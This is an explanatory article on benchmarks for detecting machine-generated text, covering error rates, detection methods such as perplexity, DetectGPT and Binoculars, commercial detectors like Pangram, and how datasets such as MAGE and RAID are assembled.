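# Benchmarks for detecting machine-generated text and how detectors are scored

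## What a detection benchmark tests

A detection benchmark is a collection of passages, each labeled as written by a person or by a language model. Researchers use it to test detectors, which are programs that estimate whether a passage is machine-generated. They give the detector the passages without the labels, then compare its estimates with the labels. A large example is *MAGE* (2023), which Yafu Li, Qintong Li and colleagues assembled from the output of 27 language models and ten existing collections of human writing.

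A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the text so far, and a selection rule picks one. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos, 2025) expresses the probability of a whole continuation as the product of each token's probability given everything before it. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 make a continuation with a probability of 0.01. A rule that always picks the most likely token produces repetitive text, while drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities produces text that looks more like a person's. The same model can therefore leave different statistical traces under different settings, and someone who has only the finished passage doesn't know which setting was used.

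A detector receives only the finished passage, without the prompt, earlier drafts, or the name of the generator (the language model that wrote a machine passage). It computes a detection score from the wording, and a higher score means that machine text is more likely. Someone then has to choose a threshold, and the detector flags every passage that scores at or above it as machine text. The midpoint of the scale is often a poor choice. Drayson and colleagues trained a detector that gives scores between 0 and 1, and its best threshold was 0.8674. Only 29% of its training passages were human text, so its scores were skewed towards "machine".

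### Four outcomes and two rates

A detector's verdict on a passage can be one of four types. A true positive is a machine-generated passage that the detector correctly flags, and a false negative is one it fails to flag. A false positive is a human-written passage that the detector wrongly flags, and a true negative is one it correctly leaves unflagged.

Suppose a detector flags 85 of a benchmark's 100 machine-generated passages and 6 of its 100 human-written ones.

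| | Detector flags it | Detector lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 machine passages | 85 true positives | 15 false negatives |
| 100 human passages | 6 false positives | 94 true negatives |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of machine passages that the detector flags, here 85 out of 100, or 85%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human passages that it flags, here 6%. Each rate uses only one row of the table, so doubling the number of human passages would not change the TPR. The FPR would also stay roughly the same if the new passages resembled the old ones.

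*MAGE* reports the same information under other names. It uses recall, the share of one class that the detector labels correctly. MachineRec is recall on machine passages, which is the same as the TPR (85% in the example). HumanRec is recall on human passages (94% in the example). The FPR is one minus HumanRec, so a HumanRec of 94% means the detector wrongly flags six in every hundred human passages.

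Neither rate means much without the other. A program that flags everything has a TPR of 100%, but also an FPR of 100%. Raising a real detector's threshold lowers both rates or leaves them unchanged, so a vendor can make either one look good by choosing the threshold. Two results in *MAGE* show how much a single summary number can hide. *MAGE* tested how well the 2023 version of ChatGPT and three annotators from university linguistics departments could tell human passages from machine-generated ones. The average of HumanRec and MachineRec was 54.5% in both cases, slightly better than guessing. But ChatGPT had a HumanRec of 96.98% and a MachineRec of 12.03%, so it labeled nearly everything human, flagging only about 3% of human passages and 12% of machine ones. The annotators flagged 39% of human passages and 48% of machine ones.

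OpenAI described its own detector, released on 31 January 2023, with two such numbers. *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), the company's announcement, reported that on a "challenge set" of English texts the classifier caught 26% of the machine text and wrongly flagged 9% of the human text. OpenAI had made it by further training a language model on pairs of human and machine texts about the same topic. The company warned that the tool was very unreliable below 1,000 characters, advised against using it for languages other than English, and asked people not to treat it as their main evidence for any decision. It withdrew the tool on 20 July 2023, citing a "low rate of accuracy".

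If a teacher runs the classifier on 1,000 essays, 100 of them machine-generated, and the published rates hold, it will flag 26 of the machine essays and 81 of the 900 human ones. About three in four flags would then fall on students who wrote their own work. If half the essays were machine-generated, only about one flag in four would be wrong, even with the same two rates. Many benchmarks, including *MAGE*'s test sets, contain roughly equal numbers of human and machine texts. This makes measurement convenient, but most classrooms don't have that balance.

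Those figures are nearly four years old, so they are weak evidence about current products. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes a June 2026 study that ran four widely used detectors on 160 academic papers. Pangram, the most consistently accurate of the four, detected AI use in 37 of 40 papers that combined human and machine text, and in 37 of 40 where a person had rewritten machine text. That is a TPR of 92.5% for each group, on material harder to detect than plain machine output. Judging Pangram also requires knowing how many wholly human papers it wrongly flagged. The study included only a few dozen such papers, so even zero wrong flags could not establish an FPR as low as 1%.

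### Seen and unseen data

A rate is measured on a particular set of passages, and the choice of passages can affect it as much as the choice of detector. Benchmarks sort passages by generator and by domain, which is a kind of writing from one source, such as news articles or film reviews. A domain or generator counts as seen if the detector's training data included passages from it, and as unseen if not. In a sound test, the training data includes none of the test passages themselves, even when their domain or generator is seen.

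A detector learns whatever separates the human texts from the machine texts in its training data, relevant or not. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, examined ten sets of scientific documents from six popular resources, on which detectors score almost perfectly. They fitted a simple statistical classifier to 27 superficial features. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.833 and 0.997, and on three of the sets it beat every detector in the comparison. The strongest cue was line breaks, which the human texts kept when they were extracted from PDF files and the machine texts lacked. When the researchers re-wrapped the lines of machine-written abstracts without changing a word, a publicly available detector reversed 20–27% of its correct decisions. A detector that relies on line breaks can therefore score very well on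 a benchmark and be useless on a student's essay.

Stylistic cues cause similar trouble and are harder to remove. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) built a detector from linguistic features so that the reasons for each decision could be inspected. The detector scored 97.34 out of 100 on a standard benchmark, but the paper concluded that many detectors depend on stylistic habits of one dataset, which are not necessarily stable signs of machine authorship, and that benchmark accuracy alone is a poor guide to performance in use.

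Detectors usually score lower on text from domains and generators absent from their training data. Drayson and colleagues trained three detectors on *MAGE* and tested them first on held-out passages from the same domains and generators, then on four new domains with machine text from GPT-4, which was not in the training data. The detector built on RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, fell from 94.0% accuracy to 80.6%. One built on the more recent ModernBERT fell less, from 94.8% to 86.1%. Because the test changed domain and generator together, it does not show which change caused the drop.

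*MAGE* also varies them separately, and unfamiliar domains were the larger problem for its best detector. When one domain at a time was left out of training, that detector still caught nearly all the machine text but wrongly flagged 61.95% of the human text. Such errors can lead to false accusations, and a vendor who quoted only the TPR would not reveal them. OpenAI warned more generally that its classifier was sometimes extremely confident and wrong on inputs very different from its training data.

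Companies keep releasing models, so detectors keep being used on text from generators they weren't trained on. Every generator in *MAGE* dates from 2023 or earlier, so almost all the generators a detector trained only on that collection has to handle today are new to it. Newer benchmarks include a test on unseen generators. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) uses two collections, one pairing human answers with ChatGPT's and the other pairing them with Mistral-7B's, and then tests its detectors on the output of five other models. It also matches the human and machine passages for length, because otherwise a detector could score well by measuring length.

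Detectors that need no training on labelled passages avoid only part of this problem. They still need a threshold, which someone has to choose using a set of passages that may not resemble the ones the detector later scores.

Testing a detector on unseen domains can reveal that it is accurate on the kind of text it was trained on but close to chance elsewhere. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, described this pattern in a complaint against Workado, a company that sold a detector to the public and advertised it as 98% accurate. In April 2025, the FTC alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content. According to the complaint, the model's training suited it only to academic writing, whereas customers submitted marketing text, as a notice in the Federal Register (2025) explains. Workado settled, and no court ruled on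 the allegations. The FTC's final order forbids the company to make claims about the effectiveness of its detectors without competent and reliable evidence.

### Who relies on the results

Schools and universities are the most visible users, and they disagree about whether to use detectors. Washington State University ended its contract for the AI detector made by Turnitin, a company best known for plagiarism software, in February 2026. WSU's memo to instructors, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection* (2026), notes that Turnitin claims an FPR of 1–2% and that other studies put it higher. Even at Turnitin's claimed rate, the detector would wrongly flag 100 to 200 of every 10,000 papers that students wrote themselves. The University of Waterloo in Canada had switched off the same detector in September 2025. Its notice, *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025), cites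 research that found detectors unreliable and biased against students whose first language is not English. Fresno State, in California, instead ran a pilot that turned detection on by default in every course using Turnitin. The university tells instructors that a high score is "not proof of misconduct" and asks them to talk to the student before making assumptions.

Editors and publishers face large numbers of submissions. The science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received about 1,100 a month in 2021 and twice that by February 2023, when its editor, Neil Clarke, temporarily closed the submission portal. Clarke told NPR that he does not screen manuscripts with detectors, though he thinks some could help editors who check the findings. The ghostwriter Sally McGraw learned from a prospective client that several detectors had flagged a writing sample which, McGraw says, contained no machine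 text. The client said that experience and fit decided the matter. McGraw now avoids certain words and constructions and no longer uses em dashes. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, says that an author can lose a contract because of a false positive and that a publisher can lose its readers' trust because of a false negative.

Online platforms can also use detectors to find automated campaigns that pass machine text off as the views of real people. OpenAI listed such campaigns among the problems its classifier might help with, and expected the classifier to affect journalists and misinformation researchers too.

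Researchers who assemble training data for new language models want to know how much of the web is already machine text, because models trained repeatedly on their own output get worse, a process called model collapse. Drayson and colleagues tried to prevent this with a detector. They drew training passages at random, giving those with lower detection scores a better chance of selection, without setting a threshold. In experiments with two small language models, this stopped the decline. When the pool held equal amounts of human and machine text, it even produced better models than training on the human text alone. A false positive does little harm here, since it only makes one human passage less likely to enter a training set. A detector could therefore be good enough for this job but, with the same error rates, unfit for deciding whether a student cheated.

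## How a detector turns a passage into a score

Detectors fall into two broad kinds. A zero-shot detector runs an existing language model over the passage and computes a score from the model's probabilities, without training on labeled passages. A trained detector is a classifier fitted to passages labeled human or machine. The best-known methods of both kinds date from 2019 to early 2024, which is old for this field, but researchers still run them as baselines in 2026.

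### Log-probability and perplexity

The simplest zero-shot score is the mean log-probability. The detector takes the logarithm of the probability that a scoring model gives to each token in the passage, then averages the results. The scoring model need not be the model that wrote the passage. A higher average means more predictable text, which the detector treats as a sign of machine authorship.

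Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, with the direction reversed, so predictable text has low perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−mean log-probability)

Suppose the scoring model gives the four tokens of a passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.125. Their product is 1/128, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 128, about 3.4. A second passage with token probabilities of 0.25, 0.03125, 0.5 and 0.0625 has a product of 1/4,096 and a perplexity of 8, equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely tokens at every step. A detector with a threshold of 5 would label the first passage machine text, because its perplexity is below the threshold, and the second human text.

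Log-perplexity should help detect machine text because developers minimize the same quantity when they train a language model, as Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) point out in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*. A model therefore tends to assign low log-perplexity to its own output. But the size of the effect depends on how the generator picked its tokens. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, measured it with AUROC, the chance that a random machine passage scores higher than a random human one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is a perfect ranking). On news articles from five models, mean log-probability reached an AUROC of 0.83 when the generators drew from all possible tokens, and 0.92 when they drew only from the most likely tokens, which together held 96% of the probability.

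Setting a threshold on a single number like this takes very little data. In a test on student essays and one generator, *MGTBench* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2023) found that the method's F1 score (a combined measure of missed machine text and wrong flags, where 1 is perfect) was 0.970 with a full training set and 0.967 with ten labeled samples. GPTZero, an early commercial detector, also used perplexity, together with "burstiness", the variation of perplexity along the passage.

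### Ranks instead of probabilities

A token with a probability of 0.05 can be the most likely token where many continuations are possible, or the second most likely where one continuation is nearly certain. The token's rank distinguishes these cases. At each position, the scoring model sorts its vocabulary by probability, and the detector records where the actual token falls in the list.

Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) used this idea to build *GLTR*, a visual aid for human readers. It colors a word green if it is among the model's ten most likely choices, yellow if it is in the top 100, red if it is in the top 1,000 and purple otherwise. Machine-generated text is mostly green and yellow. Based on GPT-2's rankings, human writers used words from outside the top 100 about 2.4 times as often as the generators did. In a test on six sources of text with 50 articles each, a simple classifier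 using the share of words in each color had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for average probability.

The tool also helped people tell human text from machine text. Thirty-five students were 54% accurate without the colors and 72% accurate with them. They always saw the uncolored texts first, though, and had a short tutorial in between, so practice may explain part of the gain.

Using GLTR as an automatic detector requires turning its colors into one number. *MAGE* counts the tokens in the top 10, top 100 and top 1,000 and feeds the counts to a logistic regression, a simple classifier that outputs a value between 0 and 1. This version therefore needs labeled passages. The method assumes that generators pick mainly from the top of the list, as they did under the usual selection rules in 2019. Gehrmann and colleagues noted that someone could force a generator to pick from further down,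 which would make the text somewhat less coherent.

GLTR also displays entropy, which measures how spread out the model's predictions for the next token are. Gehrmann and colleagues expected machine text to produce confident, low-entropy predictions, but Mitchell and colleagues more often found the opposite. They scored high entropy as a sign of machine text, but this score still performed close to chance on most of their data.

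### DetectGPT: comparing a passage with altered copies

A low perplexity can come from the topic as easily as from the author. DetectGPT, from January 2023, therefore compares the passage with slightly different versions of itself. A second model, T5, blanks out two-word stretches until 15% of the words are gone and fills the gaps with its own words. It does this about 100 times. The scoring model then computes the log-probability of the original and of every copy:

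score = log p(passage) − mean of log p(altered copies)

In base 2, the first of the two four-token passages discussed earlier has a total log-probability of −7. If three altered copies have totals of −8, −9 and −10, their mean is −9 and the score is −7 − (−9) = 2. The second passage has a total of −12. If its copies have totals of −11, −12 and −13, their mean is also −12 and the score is 0. Mitchell and colleagues also divided the score by the standard deviation of the copies' log-probabilities, which typically raised AUROC by about 0.02.

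DetectGPT is based on the idea that machine-generated text lies near a local peak of the generator's probability function, so almost any small change makes it less likely. Human text isn't expected to lie near such a peak, so a change can make it more or less likely. The score approximates the curvature of the log-probability around the passage (half the negative sum of its second derivatives, if the changes are symmetric). On fake news generated by the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-NeoX, DetectGPT reached an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier zero-shot method.

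DetectGPT looks for a peak in the generator's own probability function, so it works best when the scoring model is the generator. Mitchell and colleagues found that it did worse when they substituted another model. Someone checking an essay usually doesn't know the generator, and even if they do, its provider may not reveal the probabilities, as ChatGPT's did not when the paper came out. The copies also have to be plausible rewrites. If T5 handles a subject badly, its changes will lower the probability of any passage, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

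### Fast-DetectGPT: the same comparison in one pass

Scoring 100 copies is slow, because a change to one word alters the probabilities of all the words after it. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, avoided this by never writing out the copies. They keep the original passage fixed and ask, at each position, which other tokens the model could have chosen there. One pass over the passage gives the model's probabilities for the entire vocabulary at every position, which is all the calculation requires:

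score = (log p(passage) − μ) / σ

Here μ is the average total log-probability of passages assembled from those alternative tokens, and σ is the standard deviation of those totals. The detector can either estimate both from 10,000 random samples or compute them exactly.

Suppose the model has the same four options at each of 100 positions, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. If tokens were sampled at random with these probabilities, their base-2 log probabilities would total −175 on average, with a standard deviation of about 8.3. A passage with a total of −150 scores about 3, because its author chose likelier tokens than random sampling usually would. A passage with a total of −175 scores 0. Bao and colleagues observed similar scores, around 3 for machine text and 0 for human text.

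When one model does both the sampling and the scoring, the numerator is the passage's log-probability plus the entropy of the model's predictions. Entropy alone was a poor detector in the paper's experiments, with an AUROC of 0.50. It helps here by correcting the log-probability for an estimate of how predictable the passage could have been, given its content.

The new method took 233 seconds to do what took DetectGPT about 22 hours. It was also more accurate, with an average AUROC of 0.93 against DetectGPT's 0.72 on text from ChatGPT and GPT-4, when neither method had access to the generator's probabilities. It detected 80% of ChatGPT's text while wrongly flagging 1% of human text. It still assumes that generators choose likely tokens more often than people do, and that the stand-in scoring model ranks those tokens roughly as the generator would.

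### Binoculars: dividing by expected surprise

Hans and colleagues describe a failure they call the capybara problem. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer is unsurprising given the prompt, but a detector receives only the answer. Without the prompt, the words "capybara" and "astrophysicist" are unlikely to appear together, so the text has high perplexity and looks human-written.

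Binoculars, released in January 2024, corrects for this with two closely related language models. It divides the passage's log-perplexity by its log-cross-perplexity:

score = log-perplexity / log-cross-perplexity

The numerator measures how improbable the actual tokens are under one model. The denominator measures how improbable the second model's predictions at each position are under the first model, averaged over the passage. This estimates how improbable the tokens would be if a machine were writing in the same context. Both models must use the same token vocabulary, and the default pair is two versions of Falcon-7B.

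A low Binoculars score indicates machine text, the reverse of most scores in this section. Human passages average about 1, and the detector flags any passage that scores below 0.901. In the earlier example, the second passage has a log-perplexity of 3 in base 2 (because 2³ = 8). If its log-cross-perplexity is 3.75, it scores 0.8, and Binoculars flags it. The first passage has a log-perplexity of 1.75. If its log-cross-perplexity is also 1.75, it scores 1 and is classified as human. Perplexity alone gave the opposite classification for both passages. The capybara text scored 0.73, well below the threshold, while DetectGPT classified it as human.

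If the two models were identical, the denominator in the Binoculars score would be the average entropy. Fast-DetectGPT uses the same correction but subtracts the entropy instead of dividing by it. Hans and colleagues found that Binoculars caught over 90% of ChatGPT's text at a false positive rate of 0.01% on their datasets. The method depends on the two models being more similar to the generator than to a person. In languages that the Falcon models write poorly, such as Urdu, Binoculars often classified machine text as human.

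### Trained detectors

A trained detector usually starts from an encoder, a language model that reads the whole passage at once and represents it as a list of numbers. The usual choices are RoBERTa (2019) and Longformer (2020), which can take in longer texts. Developers add a final layer that turns the numbers into a score between 0 and 1, the model's probability that a machine wrote the passage. Then they fine-tune the model on labeled passages, adjusting its weights to reduce a penalty. The standard penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. For a machine-generated passage, the penalty is 0.69 at a score of 0.5, 0.11 at 0.9 and 0.01 at 0.99.

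The detector learns whatever lowers the penalty, including accidents such as the line breaks described earlier, rather than following a formula that looks for predictable words. *MAGE* compared several starting models under identical conditions, and Longformer had the best average recall, 90.5% against 84.6% for the larger version of RoBERTa. Their AUROCs were 0.99 and 0.98, so RoBERTa ranked passages almost as well, and its recall was lower mostly because of where the threshold fell.

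These detectors rely on new passages resembling their training data. Mitchell and colleagues tested RoBERTa detectors that OpenAI had trained on millions of GPT-2 samples. The detectors matched DetectGPT on English news, did worse on English scientific writing and failed completely on German.

*RADAR* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2023) aims to make a detector harder to fool by training it alongside a paraphraser, a second model that learns to evade it. The training data starts with 160,000 human documents and a language model's continuations of the first 30 tokens of each. The paraphraser rewrites these continuations, and its reward is the probability the detector assigns to the rewritten version being human. The detector trains on the human text, the original continuations and the paraphrases, with a lower weight on machine text because there is twice as much of it. The two models train in turn until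 the detector stops improving on separate validation data. The detector should then still recognize machine text that has been rewritten, provided that the rewriting people actually use resembles what this paraphraser learned to do.

RADAR outputs the probability that a human wrote the passage, so a high score indicates human text, not machine text.

### How the old methods perform in 2026

In April 2026, Li, Zhou and colleagues released *MGTEVAL*, a platform that runs 26 detectors, including all the methods above, under the same conditions. The table shows some of the results, including the TPR when the threshold allows an FPR of 1%.

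| Method | Year | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | 2019 or earlier | 0.94 | 30% |
| GLTR | 2019 | 0.94 | 20% |
| DetectGPT | 2023 | 0.63 | 1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 2023 | 0.96 | 85% |
| Binoculars | 2024 | 0.96 | 83% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 2019 | 0.997 | 87% |
| Longformer classifier | 2020 | 0.9999 | 100% |
| RADAR | 2023 | 0.16 | 0% |

This was a small and fairly easy test. It used about 200 passages, half of them written by humans, so an FPR of 1% corresponds to one misclassified human passage. All the machine text came from one small model, Qwen3-4B, and the Longformer and RoBERTa classifiers had been trained on passages from the same collection. DetectGPT was at a disadvantage because Li and colleagues altered the copies with a much smaller version of T5 than the original experiments used, and their scoring model had only 125 million parameters.

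RADAR's AUROC of 0.16 is far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, and a result that low is unlikely to happen by chance. Its scores were most likely read in the wrong direction, and reversing them would give an AUROC of 0.84.

Fast-DetectGPT and plain log-probability have nearly the same AUROC, but at an FPR of 1%, Fast-DetectGPT detects almost three times as much machine text. Its correction for how predictable the content is seems to matter most for the human passages that look most like machine text.

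### What a commercial detector discloses

Companies that sell detectors reveal less, but Pangram has published more than most. In their *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) describe the original version as a trained detector, but they say only that it is a slightly modified transformer, the standard architecture for language models. They rejected perplexity because it flags human-written documents that language models have seen in training, such as the Declaration of Independence.

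The developers describe the training data in the most detail. The company collected about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, before machine text was common. For each one it used, a language model wrote a "synthetic mirror" on the same topic and of about the same length, so that the classifier couldn't use topic or length to tell them apart. For a restaurant review, the prompt would ask for a review of the same business with the same star rating. The developers also removed giveaways such as "Sure, here is an essay" from the machine text.

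Training on more random examples stopped helping at around 98% accuracy, because most passages were too easy for the classifier to learn from. So the developers ran the partly trained classifier on the whole human collection, added up to 10,000 wrongly flagged documents per domain to the training data, along with new mirrors, and trained again. On human documents held back from training, the false positive rate (FPR) fell from 2.29% to 0.02%. These are the company's own figures, and the held-back documents came from the same collection as the training data.

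Later versions of Pangram changed what the score means. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used version 2, which divided an article into segments and gave each a probability of being AI-generated. Pangram 3 uses a technique called EditLens to score how much AI assistance a text shows. In *Pangram 3.3*, Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026) classify a score up to 0.25 as human, 0.25 to 0.5 as lightly assisted, 0.5 to 0.75 as moderately assisted, and 0.75 or more as AI. The software splits documents of over 450 words and scores the parts.

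Pangram has also released two small EditLens models, with their training data and source code, for non-commercial use. Outsiders can examine these models, but customers pay for a different product. That product has also changed, and The Decoder reported that version 3 would be available only until September 30, 2026.

The newspaper study also shows how much two commercial detectors can differ. The researchers ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labeled AI and 500 that it had labeled human. The two detectors disagreed on 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram had labeled AI and GPTZero labeled human. Nobody knew who had written the articles, so the comparison can't show which detector was right.

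### Predictable people and surprising machines

Every zero-shot method above treats some form of predictability as evidence that a machine wrote the text, so these methods tend to flag people who write predictably and miss machine text that is unpredictable. Famous texts are the extreme case of the first error. The US Constitution scores 0.76 on Binoculars, well inside the machine range, because language models have nearly memorized it. Binoculars flagged three of the 11 famous texts that Hans and colleagues tested. They argue that this is consistent behavior for a detector that estimates whether a language model *could* have produced the text, but each flag is still a false positive for someone deciding whether a person wrote it.

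The capybara text is a mild example of the second error. For a more extreme one, Hans and colleagues used a computer to generate random strings of tokens, which a language model or a person would almost never write. Binoculars confidently scored them as human, with an average of about 1.35.

*MAGE* suggests that predictability also affects a trained detector, even though nobody told it to measure predictability. The paper sorted test passages from unseen domains by whether its Longformer detector had classified them correctly, then measured their perplexity with a Longformer that had not been trained for detection. Longformer learned to fill in blanks, so this version of perplexity relies on the words on both sides of a token. Human passages that the detector wrongly flagged had much lower perplexity than those it classified correctly, similar to that of correctly flagged machine text. The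 machine passages it missed had higher perplexity than the ones it caught.

So the trained detector seems to have learned a version of the perplexity test by itself. The evidence is a correlation, so the detector may instead be responding to other features that predictable passages share, such as short, plain sentences. But the pattern also fits the human texts it most often flagged as machine-generated. These came from a collection of very short everyday stories and two collections of news, and *MAGE* suggests their low average perplexity as the reason.

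Masrour and colleagues, in Pangram's documentation, list templated writing, instructions and technical manuals among the texts most prone to false positives. These are among the most predictable kinds of human prose, which suggests that Pangram, too, may be more likely to flag human writing when it is predictable. However, the list also includes reference sections and dense equations, which may be flagged just because they aren't ordinary sentences.

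### Why 0.9 need not mean 90%

Many detectors give a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 can be read as a 90% chance that a machine wrote the passage only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the passages scoring near 0.9 are machine text. A detector can rank passages perfectly without being calibrated. For example, squaring every score would change 0.9 to 0.81 but leave the ranking unchanged.

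The zero-shot scores aren't on a probability scale in the first place. A Fast-DetectGPT score of 3 is a number of standard deviations, and a Binoculars score of 0.9 is a ratio that falls almost exactly on the threshold. Li and colleagues convert such scores by fitting a logistic curve to labeled passages:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αs + β)))

Here s is the raw score, and α and β are the values that best fit the labels. For example, with α = 2 and β = −3, a raw score of 3 becomes 95%, 1.5 becomes 50% and 0 becomes 5%.

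The result still depends on the share of machine text in the passages used to fit the curve. Suppose half of them were machine text, and the curve correctly turns some raw score into 0.9. That score is then nine times as common among machine passages as among human ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 essays, 100 of them machine-generated, human essays outnumber machine essays nine to one. On average, equal numbers of human and machine essays would therefore get that score, so an essay with it has a 50% chance of being machine-generated.

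Trained detectors give scores that look like probabilities, but training encourages extreme values. The training penalty keeps shrinking as a detector's score rises from 0.9 to 0.99 on passages it already classifies correctly. Training also does not guarantee that the scores remain accurate on unfamiliar text.

Other scores measure the extent of AI assistance in a text, not the detector's confidence. In Pangram 3.3, a score of 0.6 means moderate AI assistance. Even related detectors can use different cut-offs. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) used an open EditLens model with boundaries at 0.16 and 0.63. A text scoring 0.7 counts as AI-generated there but as moderately assisted in Pangram 3.3. For long documents, a percentage can instead measure how much of the text was flagged. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026)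 reports the share of a book's text windows that Pangram labeled as anything other than human. A result of 25% means that a quarter of the windows were flagged, not that there is a 25% chance that a machine wrote the book.

Whatever a score is supposed to mean, anyone with labeled passages can check how it behaves by grouping the passages by score and counting how many in each group are machine text. The Brier score condenses a similar comparison into one number. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) ran this check on Pangram 4.1 and found that the detector was rarely wrong when it reported AI. The check excluded texts in which a model had put a person's ideas into words, and its percentages apply only to the study's mix of human and machine documents.

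## How the human and machine passages are collected and labelled

Benchmark builders label each passage by where it came from, rather than by reading it and judging who wrote it. They label a passage human if they took it from an existing collection of human writing, and machine if they had a language model write it. This makes it affordable to label hundreds of thousands of passages, but a bad source or a mistake in the code that assembles the files can produce wrong labels that go unnoticed for years.

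### Choosing the human passages

*MAGE* takes its human writing from ten datasets that other researchers built for other purposes. It treats each dataset as a domain and groups the ten into seven writing tasks.

| Writing task | Source | Passages sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Change My View, a Reddit forum | 804 |
| Opinion | Yelp reviews | 1,000 |
| News | XSum, a set of news articles | 1,000 |
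| News | TLDR, a set of news articles | 777 |
| Question answering | ELI5, a set of plain-language explanations | 1,000 |
| Stories | WritingPrompts, from Reddit | 1,000 |
| Stories | ROCStories, very short everyday stories | 1,000 |
| Commonsense reasoning | HellaSwag | 1,000 |
| Explaining facts | Wikipedia paragraphs from SQuAD | 1,000 |
| Science | Abstracts from SciXGen | 1,000 |

The papers behind nine of the ten sources date from 2015 to 2021, and their age supports the "human" label. *Are AI Detectors Good Enough?* (Gritsai, Voznyuk and colleagues, 2024), a survey of benchmark quality, points out that hardly anyone used generators five years earlier, so text from that time is safe to call human. This reasoning does not apply to recent text.

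### Having models write the counterparts

*MAGE* sorts the 27 models it used into seven families: OPT (nine models), FLAN-T5 (five), LLaMA (four), OpenAI (three), BigScience (three), EleutherAI (two) and GLM-130B (one). The best-known model is GPT-3.5-turbo, which was behind ChatGPT at the time.

*MAGE* used three kinds of prompt for one XSum news article, about a photographer who accused Taylor Swift of double standards. The continuation prompt gave all 27 models the article's first 30 words, which stop mid-sentence, and had each model continue the text. The topical prompt asked for a news article under a given headline, and the specified prompt asked for a BBC News article under the same headline. *MAGE* used the topical and specified prompts only with the three OpenAI models because those models responded to them reliably.

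Each XSum article therefore has 27 + 3 + 3 = 33 machine counterparts. The 1,000 articles have 33,000 in total, of which 32,930 remained after cleaning. Yelp reviews have no titles to use in a prompt, so each has only 27 counterparts.

By this count of prompts, OpenAI's models wrote about 23% of the machine text across all ten domains, and GPT-3.5-turbo alone wrote about 8%. The rest came from models that a student in 2023 was much less likely to use. A detector's average score on *MAGE* is therefore a poor measure of how well it catches ChatGPT.

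The prompts also differ in how much they provide to the model. A continuation prompt includes a sentence written by a person, which supplies a tone and some facts, while a topical prompt leaves the model to generate all of these itself.

### Cleaning, splitting and balancing

*MAGE* normalized punctuation, removed line breaks, and dropped passages that were too long or too short. Judging by the number of prompts, this removed about 1% of the machine text.

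*MAGE* initially had around 30 machine passages for every human one, so it added more human writing from the same sources. The final Yelp data has 37,706 human reviews and 26,235 machine ones. *MAGE* then split the whole collection into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings such as the threshold, and a test set.

| Set | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 95,596 | 236,554 |
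| Validation | 29,467 | 29,462 |
| Test | 29,015 | 28,365 |

These counts add up to 448,459 passages, 34% of them human. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), a later benchmark, lists a slightly lower total of 447,000 for *MAGE*. *MAGE* reports a split of 80% training, 10% validation and 10% test, but that fits only the machine text. The extra human passages went first to the validation and test sets, to make the two classes nearly equal there, so the overall split is closer to 74%, 13% and 13%.

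At most 9,581 of the 154,078 human passages (6%) have machine counterparts. The rest come from the same domains as the machine text but don't share its topics.

### What other benchmarks do differently

HC3, the Human ChatGPT Comparison Corpus, came out in early 2023 and has a much simpler design. Each record contains a question, human answers, and ChatGPT answers, so both classes cover the same topics. Gritsai and colleagues count 58,500 human answers and 26,900 from ChatGPT. The corpus covers English and Chinese but has only one generator and one kind of writing, so a detector could do well on it by learning how ChatGPT answered questions at the time.

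*M4* (2023) added more languages, with text in Arabic, Bulgarian, Chinese, English, Indonesian, Russian and Urdu. *M4GT-Bench* (Wang, Mansurov and colleagues, 2024) extended it to nine languages, six domains and nine generators, including GPT-4 and the LLaMA-2 series. It also has tasks beyond the human-or-machine decision. One is to find where in a passage human writing ends and machine text begins, which requires a label for each position instead of one for the whole passage.

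RAID is far larger because it varies the settings as well as the models. Dugan and colleagues took about 2,000 human documents from each of eight domains, including recipes, poetry and book summaries, and put each document's title into a prompt, such as a request for a recipe with that title. Eleven models each generated one text by always picking the most likely token and another by sampling at random. The six open models each generated two more with a repetition penalty, which makes a token less likely once it has appeared. That gives 5 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 34 machine texts for every human document.

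*RAID* then adds 11 altered copies of every text, human and machine. The alterations range from visible ones, such as British spellings, deleted articles or paraphrasing, to nearly invisible ones, such as replacing a Latin letter with an identical-looking Cyrillic one. Counting the originals, there are 12 versions of each of the 14,971 human documents and 509,014 machine texts, or 6,287,820 in total. The project page now lists over 10 million documents, with 11 genres and 12 kinds of alteration.

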